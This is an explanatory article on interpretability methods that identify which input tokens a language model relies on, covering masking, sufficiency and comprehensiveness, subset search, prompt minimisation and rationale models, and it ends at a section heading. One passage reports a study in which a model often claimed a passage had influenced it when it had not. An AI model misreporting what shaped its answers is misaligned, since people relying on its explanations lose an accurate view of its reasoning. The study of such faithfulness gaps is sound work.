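# Inspecting selected input tokens to understand what a language model relies on

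## What does it mean for a language model to rely on a token?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular prompt led to a particular answer. Some explanation methods therefore focus on the input, showing a person the few words that the model used or kept in the hope that those words account for the output. Much of the literature calls such a selection a rationale. "Selected subset" is more neutral because it leaves open whether the words explain the output.

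Selecting a few tokens is especially useful when documents are long. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which human annotators marked the evidence for each answer. One consists of articles on clinical trials, averaging 4,761 tokens, and the task is to say whether a treatment raised, lowered or didn't affect some outcome. A doctor who gets the answer along with the two sentences that support it can check it in a minute. People may also prefer short selections. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) cites research in which people were more satisfied with explanations that named fewer causes. But the sentences that satisfy a reader may not be the ones the model used, and this causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

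### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A common word is often one token, while a rare surname is often split into several. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. It then uses the final layer's vector for the last token to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many experiments in this field instead use a classifier, which gives a probability for each of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative".

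Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, every token's vector yields three further vectors, known as its query, key and value. The layer multiplies the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens it can look at, converts the products into weights that sum to one, and takes the average of the values with those weights:

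$$\text{attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{p}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $p$ is the length of a single query or key, and the softmax function produces the weights. In models that write text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As its vector passes through the layers, it picks up information from those earlier tokens. This is called information mixing.

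Because later tokens can't alter an earlier token's keys and values, the software can compute these once and store them in what is called the KV cache. *Dynamic Context Pruning for Efficient and Interpretable Autoregressive Transformers* (Anagnostidis, Pavllo and colleagues, 2023) states that the computation needed to produce one more token grows in proportion to the length of the text with the cache, and with the square of the length without it. The cache takes up memory, since every token adds an entry in every layer. Engineers therefore look for entries they can permanently delete, which is called eviction, and the remaining entries are one source of selected subsets.

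### Reliance as a counterfactual

A model relies on a token to the degree that its output would change if the token were absent or different. This is a counterfactual claim, so testing it requires running the model again on an altered input. Covert and colleagues found 26 existing explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, and they point out that the logic is much older than machine learning. Psychologists call it a subtractive counterfactual (would the accident have happened if the driver had taken the usual road?), and John Stuart Mill described it in the nineteenth century as the method of difference.

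Asking a model what it used is more convenient than testing what it relied on, but its answer can be wrong and has to be checked against such a test. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) made this comparison on multiple-choice questions that came with a passage of text. It judged the passage's influence by comparing the model's answers with and without it. The model named the passage as an influence in 98% of the cases where it had been one, but also in 65% of the cases where it hadn't. Training aimed at this fault reduced the second figure to between 21% and 38%, but also lowered the first somewhat.

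The definition still leaves three things open: which output is at stake, what takes the place of a removed token, and whether tokens go one at a time or in groups. An invented film review shows how much hangs on them. The review contains the words "superb" and "wonderful", and a classifier that chooses between "positive" and "negative" gives these results:

| Text that the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
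|---|---|
| The full review | 0.95 |
| Only the word "superb" | 0.93 |
| The review without "superb" | 0.90 |
| The review without "superb" and "wonderful" | 0.40 |

If the output to be explained is the label, the model doesn't rely on "superb" at all, because it still labels the review positive without the word. If the output is the probability, removing the word has a small effect, lowering it by 0.05. The same change looks rather large when expressed as odds, which fall from 19:1 to 9:1. All three readings are valid. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which tests the explanations that language models give for their decisions, scores only whether the output changes or stays the same, and cautions that this leaves out how big or important the change is. One can also measure the probability of the correct answer instead of the answer the model gave, but the question then becomes one about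 accuracy.

When a model generates a paragraph, there is no single label to track, so researchers usually track the probability that the model assigns to the text it originally wrote. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures this probability while blanking out the prompt's sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, without restoring any.

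Researchers blank out text in different ways. That study overwrites a sentence with the token that normally marks the end of a text. Others delete the words and close the gap, or insert a neutral placeholder (both are called masking), and some swap in a word with a contrasting meaning. Masking and swapping test different things. Cutting "superb" from "a superb cast" leaves "a cast", which doesn't favor either label, whereas "a dreadful cast" is evidence for the other label. *Necessary or Sufficient?* tried both kinds of change and found that features named earlier in an explanation tended to score higher under either, but that the stronger intervention gave higher absolute scores. So the ranking of features may stay the same across methods even when their scores change.

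Another option is to fill the gap with many plausible alternatives and average the results. Covert and colleagues argue that drawing the alternatives from what is likely given the rest of the input is the only approach that respects the ordinary rules of probability. But this can make a word the model uses look unimportant. If "superb" is removed from "a superb cast" in a glowing review, the other words still make the tone clear, so the likely replacements are words like "great" and "brilliant" and the average barely moves. Covert and colleagues concede that a feature the model's computation ignores can also look important because it is correlated with one the model does use. That is acceptable for someone who wants to know what the text conveys, but it is a serious defect for someone who wants to know what the model relies on. When they explained a model that predicts income from twelve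 census features, fixed default values produced very different explanations from most of the methods that drew replacements from the data. The choice of replacement is unlikely to matter less for text, where any word can affect the sense of its neighbours.

The review was designed to show why the last choice matters. Suppose that removing "wonderful" alone also leaves a probability of 0.90. A method that removes one word at a time then gives each word a score of 0.05, so the verdict appears to depend on something else. But removing both words lowers the probability by 0.55, because either one is enough to keep it high. Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.05 if "wonderful" is still there and by 0.50 if it is already gone. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be removed. It gives each of these two words 0.275,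 which adds up to the full 0.55. Removing tokens one at a time takes one extra run per token, but a sentence of twenty tokens has more than a million possible subsets, so every practical method for long prompts tests only some of them.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two measures from DeYoung and colleagues have become the standard way to put numbers on a selected subset. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own original answer when it reads the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the selected subset. Then

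$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected tokens. Sufficiency is the loss when only the selection remains, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the loss when the selection goes, so a high value is good, and it serves as a measure of necessity. Either number can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing its supposed reasons, which counts against the selection.

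For "superb" the sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which is excellent, and the comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which is poor. The word is enough to produce the verdict on its own, but removing it barely changes the model's score. The pair "superb" and "wonderful" has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. A person who saw only "superb" and its near-perfect sufficiency would probably conclude, wrongly, that the verdict depended on that word. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, describes real cases of this pattern, in which the cited evidence becomes more adequate on its own but less necessary, because the model could have reached the same label from other cues. It recommends reading the two measures together.

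Papers differ on whether a higher sufficiency score is better, so readers need to check this before comparing published figures. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, subtract the loss from one, which makes a high score good. "Superb" would then score 0.98 before they rescale the result. *Lost in Interpretation* also treats higher as better. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) keeps the original direction but divides both measures by $f(x)$, which would raise the pair's 0.55 to 0.58. All versions share a weakness, because a text with most of its words missing may be out-of-distribution, or unlike anything the model met in training. For that reason, *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds "soft" variants, which blank tokens only in part.

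Both formulas need a definite set of tokens, but many methods only give each token a graded score, so a person has to choose a cutoff. According to *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), the most common rule is to keep a fixed percentage of tokens with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues set the cutoff at the average length of the selections that humans had made for the same dataset, or averaged the measures over several cutoffs, from the top 1% to the top 50%. A selection is easier to read than a list of scores because it leaves out information, including how close the scores were. If "superb" scores 0.31, "wonderful" scores 0.30 and there is room for only one word, the reader sees "superb" highlighted and "wonderful" in plain type, as if the model had used one and ignored the other.

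### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in it, which may be worse than getting an explanation that is obviously bad.

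Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that shows how an explanation can help users without being faithful. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People quickly do better with it, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. They would also keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

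The gap between plausibility and faithfulness can be measured. DeYoung and colleagues scored the tokens in film reviews using a classifier's attention weights and using LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME did better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with random scores at 0.058). The classifier therefore depended less on the selection that was closer to the human one. This was a single older classifier, and LIME did better on both measures on some of the other datasets, so these results don't suggest that plausibility and faithfulness generally conflict.

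Jacovi and Goldberg didn't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation shorter than the computation has to leave something out. They asked for a graded notion of faithfulness, so that researchers could say a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Faithfulness is a particular problem for highlighted text. They note that highlighting makes sense on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which they decline to endorse. "Superb" and "wonderful" are a small counterexample to that assumption, because how much one word contributes can depend on whether the other is present.

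### Selecting before reading and selecting after reading

Tokens can be selected at two points, the first of which is before the model reads the text. A researcher can mask words in the input of a trained model and run it again, or build a select-then-predict model, in which one part chooses tokens and a second part answers from those alone. In both cases, the words left out never enter the computation that produces the answer. Chan and colleagues describe the hope behind select-then-predict models as "faithfulness by construction", but report that the answering part tends to do worse than an ordinary model because it doesn't receive the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg would still treat the built-in faithfulness as a claim to be checked.

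A token can also be dropped inside the model, after the model has read it. In this case, every token has gone through at least some of the layers before its entry is removed from the KV cache. Anagnostidis and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model by later standards, to permanently drop entries they no longer needed. The models could drop up to 80% of the context with little harm to performance, and the paper presents the choice of what to drop as an insight into how the model makes decisions.

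The efficiency result shows that the model can carry on without certain stored entries, not that it could have done without the words. By the time the entry for "superb" disappears, later tokens may already have used its value. To find out whether the model relied on the word, somebody would have to delete it from the review and run the model again. An entry that stays in memory doesn't prove that the model used the token, either. In this design a token can't drop itself, and training starts from a setting that favours keeping everything, so some entries may remain only because no other token dropped them. The model also drops entries separately in each layer (tying the choices together across layers gave worse results), so "superb" can be gone from one layer and present in the next. Anyone who wants to show a reader the retained words first has to decide how many layers a word must survive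 in to count.

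## How can the tokens that matter be found by removing others?

The most direct way to find out what a trained model relies on is to mask one token at a time and measure how much the output changes. This method fails when tokens provide the same evidence. In the invented film review, "superb" and "wonderful" each got a low score because either word was enough without the other.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues found the same pattern in real beer reviews in *What made you do this?* (2019). They studied a small recurrent network, a design common before transformers, that predicted the rating for a beer's aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. Small groups of words could sustain a strong prediction with the rest of the review masked. Yet masking a typical word from one of these groups, with everything else in place, moved the prediction by only 0.011. Masking a typical word from outside the groups moved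 it by 0.000015, so the scores identified the right words, even though they made each one look almost irrelevant.

Gradients give every token a score without any masking. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of the numbers in a token's vector changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens. To select tokens, a researcher combines the numbers for each token into one score and keeps the tokens with the highest scores. But masking a word is a much larger change than the ones gradients measure. A very confident classifier may barely respond to tiny changes in any token, even if it would change its answer once a word was removed. Integrated gradients is a method meant to address this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, so that the scores roughly sum to the total change in output.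 Carter and colleagues added up absolute values when they combined the scores for each word, which discards the sign, so a word that counted against the verdict could rank as high as one that supported it.

They compared several rankings by adding words from the top of each list until the prediction passed a fixed threshold. The last row of the table shows their own method, which searches for a whole subset.

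| Method | Median share of the review needed | Largest share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |
| Searching for a subset | 3.9% | 17.3% |

In the worst case, integrated gradients needed nine-tenths of a review. Masking one word at a time did better than both of the more elaborate rankings, at least on this network. When Carter and colleagues cut every list to the length of their own selections, the top-ranked words often failed to reach the threshold. A ranking scores each word as part of the full text, so the scores may not reflect how the top few words will do by themselves.

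### Sufficient input subsets

The method in the last row looks for what Carter and colleagues call sufficient input subsets. It needs only a threshold for the output and a way to mask tokens, and it goes as follows:

1. Try masking each remaining token in turn, see which choice leaves the output highest, and mask that token for good. Repeat until every token is masked, and keep a record of the order.
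2. Starting from the fully masked text, restore tokens in reverse order, so that the last one masked comes back first. Stop as soon as the output reaches the threshold. The restored tokens form a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset, bring back all the other tokens and start again from step 1. Finish when the remaining text no longer reaches the threshold.

In the film review example, the threshold is 0.85, "superb" alone scores 0.93, and "wonderful" alone scores 0.88. If the procedure masks the neutral words first, only these two remain. It masks "wonderful" next, because that leaves the higher score, and then "superb". It then restores the words in reverse order, starting with "superb", which passes the threshold by itself and so forms the first subset.

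The procedure now masks "superb", and the rest of the review still scores 0.90. A second search ends with "wonderful", which scores 0.88 on its own and also passes the threshold. With both words masked, the review scores 0.40, so the procedure stops and reports two separate one-word explanations. Masking one word at a time had given each word an importance score of 0.05, which didn't show that either was enough on its own.

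The number of explanations depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.91, "superb" still passes, but the review without it scores only 0.90, so the procedure would return "superb" as the only explanation.

The search masks every token instead of stopping at the first drop below the threshold, because the output can fall and then recover as more of the input disappears. Carter and colleagues show this for an image classifier and a handwritten 9, where stopping at the first drop would have left a much larger set of pixels than the one they eventually found. Their procedure guarantees that removing any single token from a subset it finds would push the output below the threshold. It doesn't guarantee the smallest possible subset, because finding that would mean trying too many combinations to be practical.

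Some decisions have no sufficient subset. If a classifier answers "negative" even when every token is masked, the method has no tokens to restore and returns an empty result. Carter and colleagues regard such answers as default decisions, which are hard to attribute to anything in the text.

They found one or two subsets in most of the beer reviews, and three in at least one. Typical examples were "smell amazing wonderful" and "grapefruit mango pineapple". They also trained a second network of a different design that predicted ratings about equally well. Subsets that were sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other. So a subset describes how a particular model responds to a text, and does not necessarily summarize the evidence in the text.

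The main drawback is the amount of computation. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the first ordering takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 1 = 500,500 runs of the model, and each further subset needs nearly as many again. The trial runs within one step don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. Using gradients reduces it. One backward pass estimates the effect of masking each remaining token, and the procedure can then mask a batch of the least important ones. With batches of 50, a text of 1,000 tokens takes 20 passes. This is somewhat less accurate, because the gradient only approximates the effect of masking and doesn't account for two tokens in the same batch that can each make up for the loss of the other.

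### Optimising a mask

Instead of masking tokens one by one, a researcher can let every token be partly masked and adjust all the masks together. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word a value $\lambda_i$ between 0 (fully masked) and 1 (fully kept). The model then receives a blend of the real input $x$ and an uninformative input $b$, for which they use padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length:

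$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, b \qquad\qquad \bar{x} = (1-\lambda)\, x + \lambda b$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the selection and $\bar{x}$ is what the selection leaves behind. Because the masks are continuous, gradients show in which direction to change each of them. For a label $c$ and a text of $n$ words, the method minimises

$$-\log p(c \mid \tilde{x}) \;+\; \log p(c \mid \bar{x}) \;+\; \alpha_\lambda \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i\Big)^2 \;-\; \alpha_\sigma\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

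The first two terms measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and both shrink as the selection improves. The squared average penalises large selections, and $\alpha_\lambda$ and $\alpha_\sigma$ weight the last two terms.

The remaining term encourages compactness, meaning a few connected passages instead of scattered words. It works through the way the masks are built:

$$\lambda_j = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i \exp\big(-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i\big)\Big)$$

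Each word has a weight $w_i$ that spreads to its neighbours, and $\sigma_i$ controls how far. Rewarding a large $\sigma_i$ therefore favours smoothly weighted stretches of text. Brinner and Zarrieß justify this with the word "good", which means something else after "not". Even when there is no "not", a reader needs the neighbouring words to know that "good" isn't negated.

The comprehensiveness term changes what the method finds. With only the sufficiency and size terms, "superb" would be an excellent answer for the film review, because that one word scores 0.93. But the remaining text still scores 0.90, which adds log 0.90 = −0.11 to the total. If the selection also includes "wonderful", the remaining text scores 0.40 and the term drops to −0.92. Unless the size penalty is severe, the method will therefore return both words as one explanation, whereas the search for sufficient subsets returned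 two.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews with BERT, an early transformer. It agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked than any of the general-purpose methods they compared it with. On matching whole passages it scored 0.163, against 0.125 for the runner-up, but this is still poor agreement, since a perfect score is 1. Its sufficiency was 0.028 (lower is better) and its comprehensiveness 0.518 (higher is better). Only an approximation of Shapley values did better on both, with −0.015 and 0.728. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were calculated from the probability of the correct label, so they partly measure accuracy.

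They also removed each term in turn. Without the comprehensiveness term, the comprehensiveness score fell from 0.518 to 0.304, as expected. Without the term for connected passages, the agreement on whole passages fell from 0.163 to 0.091, but comprehensiveness rose slightly, to 0.535, and sufficiency got only a little worse. That term seems to make the selection look more like something a person would underline, without making it noticeably better evidence of what the classifier relied on.

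The optimisation takes hundreds of passes through the network, or two to three minutes per text on modern hardware for a model as small as BERT. It also needs access to gradients, so it can't be used on models that people can access only by sending text to a company's server. No real text contains a blend of half a word and half a padding token, so much of the time the method is running the model on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise during the optimisation partly to stop it from exploiting the model's odd behaviour on such inputs.

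### Cutting a prompt down to what it needs

When a large file crashes a program, software engineers can use a technique called delta debugging to automatically find the smallest piece of the file that still causes the crash. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies this technique to prompts, looking for the smallest piece of a prompt that still produces the same output.

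The algorithm splits the prompt into two halves and tests each half alone. If one of them preserves the output, it keeps that half and starts again. If neither does, it tries removing one piece at a time and drops any piece whose removal preserves the output. When no more pieces can be removed, it splits the remaining text into twice as many pieces and repeats the process, down to the smallest unit. At the end, removing any single remaining piece would change the output. Since a successful test can discard half of the text at once, the search often takes far fewer model calls than masking tokens one by one, and it requires only the model's outputs.

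When a model writes text, researchers have to define what counts as "the same output". Alfageeh and colleagues chose a task with a clear standard. Their 1,749-character prompt contained worked examples of turning a request for a Python function into a logical formula. A shortened prompt passed if, on two test inputs, the model produced the same formulas as it did with the full prompt, in both the first run and a repeat. If the second run differed from the first, the algorithm treated the result as unresolved and restored the removed text.

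Across six models, each with two settings for randomness, the search removed 65.3% of the characters on average. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Parameters | Characters removed (mean of two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 68.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24 billion | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 32 billion | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 85.8% |
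| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72 billion | 79.1% |

The two largest models needed the least text, and Alfageeh and colleagues estimate that every additional 10 billion parameters allowed the search to remove another 4.3 percentage points of the prompt. Size can't be the only factor, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma needed less of the prompt than models three times as large. A regression on what they call model family accounted for 91% of the variation, against 54% for a regression on size. But the "family" variable had six levels for six models, so its good fit mainly reflects that the two runs of each model gave similar results.

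Labels and the statements attached to them tended to remain, while notes on how one example related to the next were mostly removed. Even the task description is gone from the example that Alfageeh and colleagues print, presumably because the worked examples already convey the task. These results come from one prompt and two test inputs, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to other subjects or to the most advanced commercial models.

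A different way of shortening prompts gave the opposite result on model size, with shorter prompts sufficing for the smaller model. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible, and scored each version on its length and on how similar the resulting answer was to the original one. For two of the models in the table, the most effective search cut prompts to 4% of their original length (Llama-3.1-8B) and 19% (Qwen-2.5-32B).

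The study that rewrote prompts allowed new words, so a rewritten prompt isn't a subset of the original tokens and can't show which of them the model relied on. Its standard was also looser than the other study's, since an answer only had to resemble the original answer. Four percent of an average prompt in this collection is about five words. If five words are enough to score 0.89 out of 1 for similarity, a high score is probably easy to get. The claim that larger models need less of a prompt therefore rests on a single small experiment with a strict test, and it may not hold for other tests.

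### Telling an effect from sampling noise

The film review example assumed a classifier that gives the same probability every time. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce two different answers. If somebody masks a word and the answer changes, the masking may not be the cause. Studies of long generated answers avoid this problem by tracking the probability of an answer already written, but that requires access to the probabilities. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Alfageeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that were supposed to be identical.

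Noise is particularly harmful to a search because a search tries many shortened prompts and will accept some unreliable ones by luck. A prompt that yields the right output four times in five, for example, has a 64% chance of passing two runs in a row. Alfageeh and colleagues tested their final prompts ten more times with the randomness set to zero, and four of the six models reproduced the original output every time. One of the others, Mistral-Small-24B, produced one of the required formulas in only one run out of ten, so its prompt may have passed the repeated check during the search by luck.

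The remedy is to compare many answers with many answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, call their version distribution-based sensitivity analysis. They collect a set of answers to the original prompt, replace one token with a close neighbour (a token with a similar vector) and collect a second set. Another model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together even if the wording differs. The score for the token is the energy distance between the two sets:

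$$2 \times (\text{average distance between the sets}) - (\text{average distance within set 1}) - (\text{average distance within set 2})$$

Suppose that two answers to the original prompt differ by 0.30 on average, and so do two answers to the altered prompt. If answers to the original prompt also differ from answers to the altered one by 0.30 on average, the score is 2 × 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and the change had no visible effect. If they differ by 0.45, the score is 2 × 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.30. Rauba and colleagues repeat this for several neighbours of each token, average the scores, and calculate a p-value. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if the token had no effect.

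The p-value matters because some word in a highlighted text will always be the darkest, even if no word affects the output. In a medical example, Rauba and colleagues highlight the five words with the largest effects on a model's recommendation, but none of the effects is statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the model is stable. A reader who saw only the colours would probably have concluded that the model depended on those words. Testing every token can also mislead, because at the usual cutoff of 0.05, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would produce about 50 "significant" ones even if none of them mattered.

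Rauba and colleagues also compared the rankings of words across seven older models. The rankings correlated weakly, at 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and 0.44 for the most similar pair. They conclude that the models are sensitive to different words. That may be right, but the rankings would also correlate poorly if the measured effects were mostly noise, and the correlation between the two GPT models fluctuated until they had sampled enough answers.

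Swapping a word for a close neighbour, like averaging over likely replacements, can make the word look unimportant even when the model relies on it. It is better suited to finding dependence on details that should be irrelevant. In one of Rauba and colleagues' examples, a request for legal advice, the answer was sensitive to the person's name. Their analysis also changes one token at a time, so it would miss a pair like "superb" and "wonderful" even with unlimited samples. They leave changing several tokens at once for future work.

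### Why one subset is seldom the only one

A successful search shows that the model gives a particular output when the selected tokens stay in place and a certain filler replaces everything else. Anyone with access to the model can check this without a theory of what happens inside it, and a single run is enough if the output isn't random. In that sense, Carter and colleagues are entitled to call their method fully faithful to the model. But their claim that the decision can be "unequivocally attributed" to the subsets goes beyond what the test shows, because the model may work differently on a full text than on a nearly empty one. Nearly empty texts are out-of-distribution for most models, and the tokens that survive can look meaningless to a person.

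The result depends on what replaces the removed tokens. Carter and colleagues replaced masked words with the average of all word vectors because this changed the predictions least. Deleting the words or replacing them with a padding token changed the predictions more, though Brinner and Zarrieß chose the padding token for a different model. With another filler, some subsets that had just reached the threshold would miss it.

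There is also a stricter kind of sufficiency, which doesn't depend on a single filler. In the definition that Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, use, a subset $S$ is sufficient if the label stays the same with a probability of at least $\delta$ when other plausible content takes the place of the remaining input:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{label}(z) = \text{label}(x) \;\big|\; z_S = x_S\big] \geq \delta$$

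Here $z$ is an input that matches $x$ on the subset, with everything else sampled from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. "Superb" passes easily when the other tokens are replaced with neutral placeholders, but it might well fail this test, because some plausible texts containing it are complaints about a dreadful film with a superb cast.

Even with the filler and the threshold settled, several subsets usually qualify, because people repeat themselves. Suppose a review has ten mild compliments, any five of which reach the threshold. All 252 ways of choosing five are then valid. Carter and colleagues' procedure would return only two, because it doesn't let subsets share tokens. They imposed that rule to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read. Tiny differences in the order of masking would determine which two it returned.

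The result also depends on the method. For the film review, the search for sufficient subsets gives "superb" and "wonderful" as two separate explanations, while the optimised mask would probably give them as one. Delta debugging tests the front of a text first, so with the same threshold it would return whichever word comes earlier in the review. None of these answers is wrong. Someone who sees only the delta debugging result can find out that it is incomplete by masking the selected word and running the model again. The review still scores about 0.90, so it must contain other evidence.

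## Can a model be built to answer from only the tokens it shows?

Searching a trained model can find several subsets of tokens that would each have been enough for its answer, but the model read the whole text and may have used any of it. In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and passes some of the tokens to a predictor, which answers from those tokens alone. If the selector in the film review example passes on only "superb", we know without a search that the predictor didn't read "wonderful".

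### Learning which tokens to keep

Most later work builds on the design of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their selector computes a probability for each word and draws a gate $z_t$ at random with that probability. A gate of 1 keeps the word, and a gate of 0 hides it. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Both parts learn only from the correct answers, which in the main experiment were the ratings that reviewers had given to a beer's look, smell or palate. For a review $x$ with the correct rating $y$, the cost of a set of gates $z$ is

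$$\text{cost}(z) = \big(\text{pred}(z, x) - y\big)^2 + \alpha_1 \sum_t z_t + \alpha_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $\text{pred}(z, x)$ is the rating that the predictor gives after reading only the kept words. The first term is the error. The second charges for every kept word, since otherwise the selector could simply keep the whole text. The third charges for every switch between keeping and hiding, which discourages scattered selections. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review involve two switches, while three isolated words involve six. Lei and colleagues set $\alpha_2$ to twice $\alpha_1$, so the adjacent words cost $7\alpha_1$ and the isolated ones $15\alpha_1$.

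The difficulty lies in training the selector. Raising a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 nearly always leaves the drawn gate as it was, so the usual backward pass finds no slope to follow from the error back to the selector. Averaging the cost over every possible set of gates would solve this, but the average beer review has 145 words and therefore far too many sets to try. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few sets and rely on an identity, the basis of a technique called REINFORCE:

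$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the selector's parameters and $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the probability of drawing those gates. Each update makes the drawn set less likely in proportion to its cost. Since the cost is never negative, even a good set becomes slightly less likely when it is drawn. It becomes more likely over many updates only because bad sets are penalized more.

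This works on average, but individual updates are very noisy because all the words in a draw share one loss. If a draw keeps "superb" and "the" and the prediction is right, both gates get the same credit, and it takes many more draws to establish that "the" contributed nothing. Meanwhile, the predictor is learning from whatever words the selector keeps, so each has to adapt as the other changes.

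The design can still work well. Lei and colleagues tested it on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. For look, 96.3% of the words the selector kept came from the right sentences, compared with 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Choosing the words with the highest attention weights in a comparison model gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. But these figures measure plausibility, and a neutral word counts as a hit if it is in the right sentence. Lei and colleagues also made the task easier by training on reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual. In the full collection, words about taste could predict the smell rating fairly well.

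Hiding text doesn't always make the answers worse. In a second experiment, a model looked for similar questions in a technical forum. It scored 54.6 out of 100 on a ranking measure when it read only the 12% of words a selector kept, and 53.0 when it read the full body of the question without its title. Lei and colleagues describe these questions as full of irrelevant details, which probably explains why leaving out most of the text did no harm.

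### Gates that can be partly open

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the all-or-nothing gate with one that can also take values in between. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it to $k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}$, where the selector chooses $a$ and $b$ for each word.
3. Stretch the result so that it runs from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, for example with $t = 1.2k - 0.1$.
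4. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

With $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $t = -0.06$ and closes the gate. A draw of 0.5 leaves it at 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 opens it fully. The gate is closed 16% of the time, fully open 21% of the time and partly open 63% of the time. Because the randomness comes from outside the selector, a small change in $a$ or $b$ moves a partly open gate by a small amount, which gives the backward pass a usable gradient. The expected number of kept words also has an exact formula, so a researcher can set a target share of the text and let training adjust the length penalty until the selector keeps that share. When Bastings and colleagues tried to set the share this way with all-or-nothing gates, training became unstable and could end with every word selected.

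On the beer reviews, the new gates raised the share of correctly placed words from 94.8% to 98.1% for look and from 80.5% to 89.8% for palate, while selecting about the same amount of text. Bastings and colleagues also used their model to sort film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Using about 40% of the words, it sorted 45.8% of the sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for all-or-nothing gates and 47.4% for a model given every word.

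The disadvantage is that some gates may stay partly open after training, so a word shown as selected may have reached the predictor at only a third of its normal strength. Words with a closed gate are still completely hidden, but highlighting all the others in the same colour will overstate the role of some of them.

### Training the parts separately

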